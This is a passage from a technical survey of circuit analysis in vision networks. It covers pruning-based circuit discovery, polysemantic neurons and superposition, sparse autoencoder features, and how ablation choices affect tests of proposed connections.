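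Newer work also uses learned features as nodes. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train a single set of sparse features on two vision models to compare the models' circuits (*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*).

Most of these methods for choosing edges leave out inhibition. Hohman and colleagues slide a kernel over the upstream neuron's map and take the largest resulting value. A kernel with only negative weights can't produce a positive value, so it will rarely rank in the top five. Rajaram and colleagues keep the neurons with the largest total attribution, which ranks inhibitory ones last, and *Granular Concept Circuits* replaces negative effects with zero. Any of these three methods could find the left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors in InceptionV1 but would miss the inhibition between them. ActGrad takes absolute values, so it can keep inhibitory kernels as long as they don't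 reduce the next neuron's activity to zero.

*Granular Concept Circuits* requires connected neurons to respond to similar images. This removes connections that are hard to explain, but it can also remove real ones. For example, a wheel detector that excites a car neuron may respond most strongly to photographs of bicycles. In a user study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is weak evidence that the connections are correct, because the method had already removed those between neurons with dissimilar images.

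### What the tests of these graphs found

*Summit* shows what researchers can learn from inspection alone. In the graph for the tench, a fish, Hohman and colleagues found many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and no fish detectors before module 4d. Most of the tench photographs in the dataset show a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines, contained no detectors for people. This makes it plausible that the network uses hands to recognize tench, but the graph does not test this, because it counts only active neurons and their contributions to the next layer. The researchers had to exclude five neurons that looked important in many categories only because they were always strongly active. One of these responds to the frame of the image.

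Rajaram and colleagues first checked their method against the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. Using 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the method recovered the car neuron in module 4c and all three of its inputs from module 4b, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

The researchers then created a task in which they knew what the intermediate steps should be. Each image combined objects from two ImageNet categories, and an InceptionV1 network learned to name the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". When the researchers disabled the circuit for one object, accuracy fell on pairs that included that object and rose slightly on the others. With its sports car circuit disabled, the network gave about equal probability to every pair that included a loafer when it was shown a sports car next to a loafer.

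Disabling the neurons with the largest weights had a negligible effect, as did disabling random ones. Disabling the most active neurons had a larger effect, but not as large as disabling those chosen by activation times gradient. Some neurons were strongly active on an object without affecting the answer, so a graph that relies on activity can include neurons that don't contribute to the answer.

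In *Granular Concept Circuits*, zeroing the neurons in the circuits lowered the average category score by 8.6 points across four convolutional networks. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35 points, and zeroing neurons outside the circuits lowered it by less than 2. The score therefore depended on neurons in the circuits, but the experiment did not test whether the circuits could produce the score without the rest of the network.

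### Circuits that survive changes to the images

A circuit that changes when a researcher swaps a few photographs of crocodiles for others may reflect the photographs more than how the network recognizes crocodiles. Anani and colleagues designed their method to rule this out.

For each category, they start with 50 photographs and delete each one with 60% probability, leaving about 20. They run an ordinary circuit search on the remaining photographs, and repeat this process 1,000 times with different deletions. They include a neuron in the final circuit if they can be confident that the search would select it in more than 95% of such runs.

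A guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60% of the runs that photograph is missing anyway, so the result is the same. At most 40% of the runs can change, and a neuron that appeared in 95% of them must still appear in at least 55%. In general, if $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, a majority survives $r$ changes as long as

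$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee in the main vision experiments covers a change to one of the 50 photographs. Raising $p$ to 0.9 would cover five changes, but would leave only about five photographs in each run.

Anani and colleagues say the guarantee means that the circuit stays unchanged, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports. A neuron whose share falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority, but the method would leave it out of a new circuit because it no longer meets the 95% requirement. A stable circuit can also be inaccurate, since a search that returned the same neurons for any photographs would be perfectly stable.

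The method seems to make circuits more consistent than it guarantees. When the researchers repeated the search on different kinds of images of the same categories, the new circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than circuits from the ordinary search did. In visualizations of the circuit for "digital watch", the stable neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists.

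### Circuits that outperform the full network

Several studies report circuits that do better than the whole network, which an exact copy of a neuron's activity couldn't do. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 output neurons. They evaluated the circuits with a new measure, circuit substitution accuracy, which is meant to show how well a circuit preserves the output neuron's original function.

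The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. Removing connections raised the scores at first, to a median peak of 188% of the unpruned value, with a median of 13.3% of the connections remaining. The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition. Suppose the output for "tabby cat" computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ detects stripes and $b$ detects tigers. Removing $b$ raises the output on a tabby that looks slightly like a tiger, but also on tigers, so the pruned circuit could recognize more tabbies and be worse at telling them apart from tigers.

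Anani and colleagues report a similar improvement. On ImageNet photographs, the full ResNet-101 was 78% accurate, ordinary circuits reached 83%, and the more stable circuits reached 95% with about a third of the neurons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network scored 7% and the stable circuits scored 94%.

These figures don't show that the circuits are better classifiers. The researchers tested each category's circuit only on images of that category, and for the ImageNet figures they used the same images to find the circuit. A circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. One result suggests that the circuits may over-predict their own categories. The paper describes ImageNet-O as containing only objects from outside the ImageNet categories, but the circuits gave the supposedly correct ImageNet category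 for 98% of its images, compared with 81% for the full network. To check for over-prediction, the researchers would have to run the crocodile circuit on photographs of lizards and logs and count how often it classified them as crocodiles.

### Whether the network uses the circuit

Pruning keeps the original weights, so every kernel in a circuit exists in the network. But the network may not rely on the circuit in the way the diagram suggests, even when the circuit reproduces the neuron's activity perfectly.

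Suppose a neuron computes $a + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, which is the larger of $a$ and $b$, and that $a$ and $b$ are equal on every image. One circuit keeps only the connection from $a$, and another keeps only the path from $b$ through the ReLU. Both match the neuron exactly on all images, although they have no connections in common. The table gives the values for an image where both activations are 2.

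| | Nothing changed | $a$ set to zero | $b$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit with only $a$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Circuit with only $b$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the full network, either upstream neuron is enough to activate the neuron. Each circuit includes only one of them, so removing that input silences the neuron in the circuit but not in the full network.

Real networks can also have different circuits for the same neuron. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez rescaled the ActGrad scores so that every layer had the same range. For 20 neurons in the AlexNet with the penalty, circuits with 10% of the kernels included almost all the first-layer kernels before rescaling, but only 35 to 60% of them afterward. Across the networks tested, circuits found with rescaling preserved activity better for some neurons and worse for others, so accuracy alone was not a reason to prefer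 one set of kernels.

Matching activity is therefore better evidence that a set of connections can reproduce the neuron's activity than that the network depends on them. A stronger test is to make the same interventions in the circuit and the full network and compare the results, as Geiger and colleagues require for a simplified model. In the example above, setting $a$ to zero in both would show that the first circuit is incomplete.

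Which neurons to include also depends on the circuit's purpose. Leaving out the hand and wrist neurons gives a circuit for "digital watch" that is closer to what people mean by a watch. But if the full network recognizes watches partly by the wrists they are on, as it may recognize tench by the hands that hold them, a circuit without those neurons describes the network less accurately.

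## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A circuit search can keep all the right kernels and still produce a diagram that is hard to read, because many neurons have no single label. For example, neuron 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1 (written 4e:55) fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle feature shared by all three, because feature visualization shows the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such neurons polysemantic.

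A single feature visualization is a poor label for 4e:55 because the image might show a cat's face and no car. Someone who labels the neuron "cat face" and finds a large kernel from a headlight detector will have to dismiss the kernel as noise or invent a reason for it. Dataset examples or further visualizations can reveal the neuron's other meanings, but even a complete list is not enough to interpret the kernel.

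### One kernel for 25 connections

If an upstream neuron has five meanings and a downstream neuron has five, the kernel between them represents 25 possible connections, which Olah and colleagues point out we can't consider individually. The same weights apply whichever of the five things made the upstream neuron fire. For example, 4e:55 might have a positive weight to a later cat detector because cat faces are evidence of cats. A car front that activates 4e:55 equally strongly would then excite the cat detector by the same amount, and another kernel would have to cancel that excitation. The weight diagram would show two kernels of opposite sign, but not that one exists to correct a side effect of the other.

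### Superposition

The car neuron in module 4c responds to windows above wheels and seems to have only one meaning. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, even though one would expect another car neuron there.

Module 4c had already separated cars from everything else, and the next layer mixed them back in with dogs. This is a clue to why polysemantic neurons exist, because it shows that a neuron can respond to both even when the network has already told them apart. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they explain it as a way for a layer to represent more features than it has neurons. In a layer of $n$ neurons, only $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

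A toy example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Neuron 1 fires for Irish setters and cars, and neuron 2 fires for spaniels and cars. Three detectors in the next layer recover the features:

| Image contains | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Setter: $\text{ReLU}(n_1-n_2)$ | Spaniel: $\text{ReLU}(n_2-n_1)$ | Car: $\text{ReLU}(n_1+n_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
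| Spaniel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Setter and spaniel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Setter and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The detectors are right whenever only one of the three things is present. They can't distinguish a setter next to a spaniel from a car, so the arrangement is useful only if such combinations are rare.

Suppose a researcher has labeled neuron 1 "setter" and neuron 2 "spaniel". Under these labels, the kernels to the car detector would mean that setters and spaniels both excite it, which makes no sense. The kernels to the setter detector seem reasonable, since setters excite it and spaniels inhibit it, much like the opposing dog heads. But the negative weight from neuron 2 also stops the setter detector from firing on cars, which the labels don't show.

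Olah and colleagues only presume that superposition lets the network use fewer neurons, and one car circuit can't establish this. The circuit better supports the narrower claim that the network can represent a feature on its own in one layer and mix it with others in the next.

### Separate circuits for terriers and metal

A polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a visual feature they share but people overlook. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* tests this by pruning kernels while preserving the neuron's response to one group of images, such as the cats. If the neuron detects a shared feature, the kernels that produce its response to cats should also produce its response to cars. If it combines separate computations, pruning for one group should damage the response to the other.

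To find neurons that might respond to several unrelated things, the researchers took the 300 image patches that most activated each convolutional neuron in the AlexNet they had trained for sparse connections. They recorded how the neuron's whole layer responded to each patch and looked for clusters in these responses. If the patches fall into distinct clusters, the neuron responds similarly to some images that produce different responses in the rest of its layer.

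One such neuron, conv5:9, responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers scored the kernels separately for the two groups and built circuits of 70 sizes for each, from 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%. As the circuits shrank, each one stopped responding to the other group well before it stopped responding to its own. The terrier and metal circuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer, which detects simple edges and spots, but fewer in later layers. The two circuits' feature visualizations also looked clearly different.

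Two small circuits might differ only because the researchers found them with different photographs. As a control, they mixed the photographs of terriers and metal cylinders, split the mixture in half at random, and pruned for each half. The two resulting circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the neuron's response to the other half as well as to its own. The separation between the original circuits therefore depends on the difference between terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers could split a second neuron, which responds to monkey faces and written text, in the same way.

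The experiment makes a hidden common feature unlikely for these two neurons. It provides less evidence about polysemantic neurons in general, because the search selected neurons whose images already formed clear clusters. Separable circuits also don't prove that a neuron's meanings are unrelated. The circle detector conv4:53 had nearly separate circuits for arcs at different angles, even though most people would call "circle" one meaning.

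Every line in the terrier diagram shows a connection involved in the terrier response, which helps in tracing connections. The neurons in the diagram can still be polysemantic, and each needs its own label.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to every neuron in a layer without pruning anything. For each of the 100 images that most activate a neuron, it scores every neuron in the previous layer by activation times gradient. It then groups the 100 lists of scores into clusters, usually two, and treats each cluster as a "virtual neuron". To decide which virtual neuron is active on a new image, it computes the scores for that image and finds the nearest cluster.

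Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2a + 4b + c)$, where $a$ responds to whiskers, $b$ to headlights and $c$ to rounded outlines. An image of a cat with $a=2$, $b=0$ and $c=1$ has scores of 4, 0 and 1. An image of a car with $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=1$ has scores of 0, 4 and 1. The neuron's activation is 5 on both images, but the scores separate them easily.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the next-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It separated one ResNet-50 neuron's responses into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. They used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to measure how similar the image patches in each cluster were. By this measure, clustering by upstream scores gave more coherent groups than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, perhaps because those activations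 reflect everything in the photograph, including airplanes and boats unrelated to the neuron.

By the same measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet-50 were noticeably more polysemantic than the rest. This suggests that most neurons there have one main theme, but CLIP compares images by appearance, so its groupings can misrepresent what a neuron detects. For example, neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs. The number of clusters is also a choice. With two clusters, the method splits neurons that have only one meaning and can't fully separate the meanings of neurons that have three.

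A virtual neuron is a way of sorting images, so it has no weights that a researcher could inspect or change. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into actual subunits by dividing up the neuron's incoming weights. If one cluster clearly depends more on an upstream neuron than the others do, its subunit gets the whole weight. If no cluster or group of clusters stands out, all the subunits share it equally. In the example, this gives

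$$\text{cat subunit} = 2a + 0.5c, \qquad \text{car subunit} = 4b + 0.5c.$$

On the cat photograph, the subunits have values of 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 5. The subunits' weights and biases always sum to the original weights and bias, so the network's output doesn't change for any image. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were competitive with or better than those of other methods at having a single theme.

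This nearly separates the 25 connections, since each meaning of the downstream neuron now has its own weight from each upstream neuron. But it doesn't separate the meanings of the upstream neurons. If $a$ fired for both whiskers and headlights, cats and cars would activate the downstream neuron through the same weight. Dividing that weight couldn't separate them, so the researcher would have to split $a$ first.

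### Replacing neurons with learned features

Sparse autoencoders drop the assumption that neurons are the right units. Let $x$ be the list of activations of all neurons in a layer at one position of the image. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (how much each neuron takes part in it), $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually several times as many features as neurons. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero, either with a penalty on their total (an L1 penalty) or by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

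In the toy example, an autoencoder might learn the directions $(1,0)$ for setters, $(0,1)$ for spaniels and $(1,1)$ for cars. It could then reconstruct the activations $(1,1)$ as one car or as a setter plus a spaniel. Sparsity favors the car because it takes only one feature. This is usually right if cars are more common than pairs of dogs, but that depends on the data, and the network's weights don't guarantee it.

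Gorton trained autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as neurons on the first five layers of InceptionV1 that the original circuits research had studied. The best test case was the family of curve detectors in module 3b, which has gaps at some angles where no neuron responds. Gorton measured the learned features' responses to artificial curves of many angles and radii, and looked at photographs from ten levels of activation. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would have missed the curve detectors that filled the gaps, and all their connections.

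The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons too. The original researchers had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in an early layer, which split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and complex edge patterns. Neuron 359 in module 3b responds to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both.

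Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the view that the neuron combines two separate curve detectors. It also shows that the list of features depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and for a less familiar neuron it would be hard to tell which penalty gave the right list.

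The choice of neurons to include also matters. To save computation, Gorton trained the main autoencoder for module 3b only on the branch with 5×5 kernels, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. In a later autoencoder trained on the whole module, no feature did. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many seemed to be spread across several branches. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so leaving out the other branches affects them less than most features. The paper presents examples but does not estimate how many features are interpretable.

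### Weights between features

Once both layers have features, we need a new definition of a direct weight. Olah and colleagues had already given one for directions, which Bozoukov applies to autoencoder features. For an upstream feature $p$ with direction $d_p$ and a downstream feature $q$ with direction $e_q$, the kernel between the features is

$$V_{pq}(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} d_{p,i}\,K_{ij}(u,v)\,e_{q,j}.$$

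Each kernel between two neurons counts in proportion to how much the upstream neuron takes part in $p$ and the downstream neuron in $q$.

Switching to features resolves most of the confusion in the toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 both carry the car feature, and their weights to the setter detector are 1 and −1. The car feature's weight to that detector is $1 - 1 = 0$, so a car on its own doesn't affect it. The car feature's weight to the car detector is $1 + 1 = 2$. The setter feature still has an interference weight of 1 to the car detector, a side effect of packing three features into two neurons. The detector's bias of −1 cancels this weight. Switching to features makes interference weights easier to recognize but doesn't remove them.

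The formula has limits. It ignores the ReLU between the layers, as expanded weights do. It also treats $e_q$ as the direction that activates feature $q$. An autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect features and another to rebuild the layer from them, and the two can point in different directions. Bozoukov made the two sets identical, so the distinction doesn't matter in that work. Each autoencoder also kept only the 32 most active features at a position, so an upstream feature can turn off a downstream one without any negative weight, by making another feature rank higher.

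### Ablating a feature

The alternative is to change a feature and see what happens in the next layer. Bozoukov describes the following steps:

1. Find the activations most closely related to the feature.
2. Ablate them.
3. Find the activations in the next layer that change most.
4. Find the feature whose direction is most similar to these activations, measured by cosine similarity.

This measures a causal effect, at least up to the third step, because the network runs with its ReLUs in place. The last step is weaker, because the most similar feature may not be one that changed. Suppose the next layer has features with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.7,0.7)$, and the ablation removes equal amounts of the first two. The affected activations point along $(1,1)$, so the third feature has the highest cosine similarity even though it did not change. It would be more direct to compare how active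 each feature is in the next layer's autoencoder before and after the ablation.

An earlier project, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), did something closer to this. It placed autoencoders throughout VGG16, intervened on their codes (the values of the learned features), and recorded the effects on the codes of later layers and on the network's prediction. On one image, the largest effect of any feature on the prediction was 0.13.

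In Bozoukov's main circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in module 4b feed an animal feature in 4c. That feature feeds three in 4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Neurons from the 5×5 branch make up about 40% of the 4c feature's weight. Bozoukov takes the circuit as evidence that branches with the same kernel size specialize in similar things from layer to layer.

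The circuit is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for its connections is thin. The paper doesn't report whether the connections were found from the weights or by ablation, or how large any effect was. Without the effects of other 4b features for comparison, we can't tell whether the left-facing and right-facing animal features are the main inputs or two of many.

### Different autoencoders, different features

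A kernel between two features, unlike one between two neurons, also depends on the autoencoders, and retraining them from a different random starting point (seed) gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down a layer's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

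Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, matched features from different training runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. For a common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical features. They suggest that roughly half the features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed. The average can't establish that, because it would be the same if every feature changed moderately.

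Their proposed solution keeps each feature close to combinations of real activations, and the average similarity rose to 0.93. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs of this method began with the same set of directions, so the runs already matched before training. When they gave the runs different starting points on a small language model, the method's features differed more between runs than the ordinary autoencoder's did (an average distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17).

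How much this matters for circuits depends on which features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer and predict the model's output, while each unstable feature has little effect alone. The unstable features still reflect real structure, because a group of them can span the same small subspace in every run even though the individual features differ. A connection to the whole group could therefore be reproducible even if the connections to its individual features are not.

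Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features from different seeds have similar causal effects. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its closest match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and number of features, so even in the best setting nearly a third of the matches had a noticeably different effect. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance. The models were vision transformers, and nobody seems to have run the same test on InceptionV1.

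### What the reconstruction leaves out

Autoencoders also miss part of the layer's activity. They left about 10% of its variance unexplained in two of Li's settings, and Fel and colleagues' autoencoders left 10 to 16% unexplained on DINOv2. A connection that runs through this remainder can't appear in a diagram of features, and it may matter more than the remainder's share of the variance suggests. If the researcher replaces the layer's activity with the reconstruction, losing the remainder also changes the network's behavior, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a feature. Li avoided this problem by subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original activity, which left the remainder in place.

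Fel and colleagues also compared the features with the network's own weights. In an image classifier, the last layer has one list of weights for each category, and one might expect a good set of features to include a direction close to each list. The average similarity between a list and its closest feature was only 0.23 to 0.33 for ordinary autoencoders on ResNet50, and about 0.17 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

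These scores make the match look worse than it is, because the direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that detects it. In the toy example, setters activate the neurons along $(1,0)$, but the setter detector has weights $(1,-1)$ so that cars don't activate it. The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.71, even though the feature is exactly right. Superposition therefore accounts for some of the mismatch, but we don't know how much.

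The most useful check on a proposed connection between two learned features is to retrain both autoencoders with new seeds and see whether a similar connection appears. If a curve feature responds to the right artificial curves, that is some evidence for the feature that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. But the kernel from that feature to a learned feature in the next layer combines the network's weights with two sets of directions that come from the researcher's training of the autoencoders.

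## Testing a proposed connection by changing the network

Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Researchers have rarely met this standard in image-recognition networks. The table lists the tests they do use in order of how easily a wrong account of a connection could pass them, easiest first.

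| Test | What the researcher changes | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the response to new images | The image | Which upstream neurons cause the response |
| Remove a neuron or kernel | One part of the network | Whether that part does what its label suggests |
| Edit a weight and predict the result | A weight, to a chosen new value | Whether other routes do the same job |
| Rebuild the circuit by hand | Nothing in the original, since the weights belong to a new network | Whether the original works the same way |

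Removal is a weaker test than editing because we can often predict only that something will get worse, and damage almost anywhere can make a network worse. An edit allows a more specific prediction, such as that a neuron will start to respond to wheels above windows. Rebuilding is last because a wrong account is unlikely to produce a working detector by luck, but rebuilding does not change the network that the account describes.

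### The seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The curve detectors in module 3b have the most thorough case of any neurons in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for them:

| Argument | What the researchers did | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to activate the neurons, which reliably gave curves | On the image |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate the neurons strongly or moderately | None |
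| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds | On the image |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next one started | On the image |
| Feature implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | None |
| Feature use | Checked that the neurons downstream detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals | None |
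| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights of a new network by hand to detect curves | None on InceptionV1 |

None of the seven arguments involves changing a neuron or weight in InceptionV1 and measuring the effect on another neuron. The case is still stronger than this omission suggests, because the interventions on images support the labels and the kernels between adjacent layers determine how one neuron affects the next. But the arguments don't establish how much the many smaller weights contribute.

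### Removing a head detector

In a set of slides, Olah discusses how researchers can know they aren't fooling themselves and reports a test on InceptionV1. The researchers removed a neuron from the circuit that has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Without this neuron, which detects a right-facing head with a neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

We would expect this result if the label were correct, and a general dog detector would probably not have produced it. But the slides give no accuracy figures. We would also want to know how the network did on animals facing left, and how much removing a different neuron from the same layer hurts accuracy. If removing any active neuron hurt accuracy on both kinds of photograph, the result would be much less interesting.

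The removal also tests an effect on the output, not a connection between two neurons. To test the inhibition between the pathways, the researchers could have recorded the activation of the next left-facing detector on photographs that contain evidence for both directions. This activation should rise when the right-facing detector is removed. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they planned to test their theory of this circuit by editing its weights.

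### What to put in the neuron's place

A researcher removes a neuron by replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result of the test. Suppose an upstream neuron's activation $a$ is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a downstream neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a-2)$. On a photograph of a car, $a$ is 6 and the output is 4.

| Replacement for $a$ | New value | Output | Measured effect |
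|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average over many images | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation on the same photograph with the wheels painted out | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three effects are correct, but they measure different things. Setting the neuron to zero measures everything it contributes, including what it contributes on every image. Setting it to its average measures how far this photograph departs from a typical one. Setting it to the swapped-in value measures what the wheels contribute through this neuron.

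Setting a neuron to zero can mislead if the neuron is never silent, because later neurons then receive inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes this problem in transformers, where every component adds its output to a shared stream. Zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers. To maintain good performance, the researchers had to keep more components when they set the rest to zero than when they set them to their average values. ResNets also add outputs together through their skip connections, so they may have a similar problem. Zero is an ordinary value, though, for a neuron that is silent on most images.

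For such a neuron, the average is the strange choice. If the neuron fires at 10 in one position out of 100 and stays at 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1, a value it might never take. Filling the whole map with 0.1 also erases where the neuron fired. A kernel whose weights sum to zero would pass on nothing from that map, except at the edges of the image.

Swapped-in activity is more realistic, but its effect depends on the second image. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) used this method on vision transformers. It replaced the activity on every connection outside a proposed circuit with activity from photographs in which a computer had filled in the main object with plausible background. This keeps the activity close to normal but can hide part of a connection's effect. For example, if a "wheel" neuron also responds to roads and the road is still in the second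 image, the swap preserves the neuron's response to the road.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the component with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Some of the damage from an ordinary ablation comes from the inserted value rather than the loss of the component's information, so replacing a component with zeros, averages or activity from random images tends to overstate its importance. There is no formula for the best constant, but gradient descent can find a good one. In the example above, the average happens to be the constant that best preserves the output (measured by squared error), because the ReLU doesn't cut anything off between 4 and 6. Zero would make the output too low by 3 on average.

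### One connection or many

Removing a neuron cuts all its outgoing connections. If the downstream neuron is in the next module of InceptionV1, there is only one route between the two, so removing the upstream neuron has exactly the same effect on the downstream one as cutting their connection. For neurons further downstream, the removal also acts through every other neuron that the upstream neuron feeds.

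To change a single connection, the researcher can give one downstream neuron the replacement activity and all the others the original activity. This experiment tests a claim about how the connection behaves, for example that its effect is large on ordinary photographs of cars and small on everything else. The researcher can already tell from the kernel whether the connection exists.

Removing neurons one at a time can also hide a property's importance. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews earlier tests of whether a network needs neurons that respond mainly to one category. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes worse. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single neurons, but when they removed neurons cumulatively, their results suggested that selectivity was useful. Bolei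 Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy for specific categories, though not always the one it responded to most. Accuracy for other categories could rise enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Leavitt and Morcos think that relying on single-neuron ablation could explain these conflicts. Several neurons may have the same function, so removing one has little effect. Ablation also only measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it, so it can't establish whether the network had to learn such a neuron.

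They therefore changed the training instead. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the category it prefers and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. (They also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) During training, they penalized or rewarded high values of this index. In a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

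This was a useful warning against assuming that a network needs a neuron because the neuron has a clear preference, but it is not evidence that the neurons in InceptionV1 diagrams are unimportant. The penalty produced different networks, and a network can rely on selective neurons even if another network does well without them. A neuron can also prefer a visual feature without preferring a category. A good wheel detector would fire for cars, buses and bicycles, so it might have a low index.

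### Which images, and compared with what

A small experiment on a CIFAR-10 network shows why the choice of images and baseline matters. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) chose eight of the network's 224 neurons for each category, from those whose strongest association was with that category. They set these neurons to zero and tested the network on 100 photographs of the category. Average accuracy across the ten categories fell from 100% to 61.7%.

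The researchers had chosen photographs that the network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and was likely to drop somewhat whichever neurons they removed. Removing eight random neurons as a baseline lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 38.3 for the eight selected ones. The gap between selected and random neurons was 11.2 points with three neurons, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. This suggests that recognition of a category depends on a group of neurons.

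The selection worked badly for one category, deer, where the selected neurons did only 4.7 points more damage than random ones. The average doesn't show this, and a test on deer alone might suggest that the selected neurons hardly matter.

A random baseline must at least remove the same number of neurons. But many random neurons may be nearly inactive on photographs of dogs, and setting those to zero changes very little. A harder test would compare the selected neurons with others from the same layer that are equally active on those photographs but respond more strongly to another category.

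Chouman and colleagues also tested what they call sufficiency. They gave the network a photograph of one category and multiplied the activations of eight neurons associated with another category by 30, 50 or 70. The prediction switched to the other category in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random neurons. These neurons can push the network toward a category, but multiplying their activations by even 30 takes them far outside their normal range, so the test does not establish that their ordinary activity is enough for the network to recognize that category.

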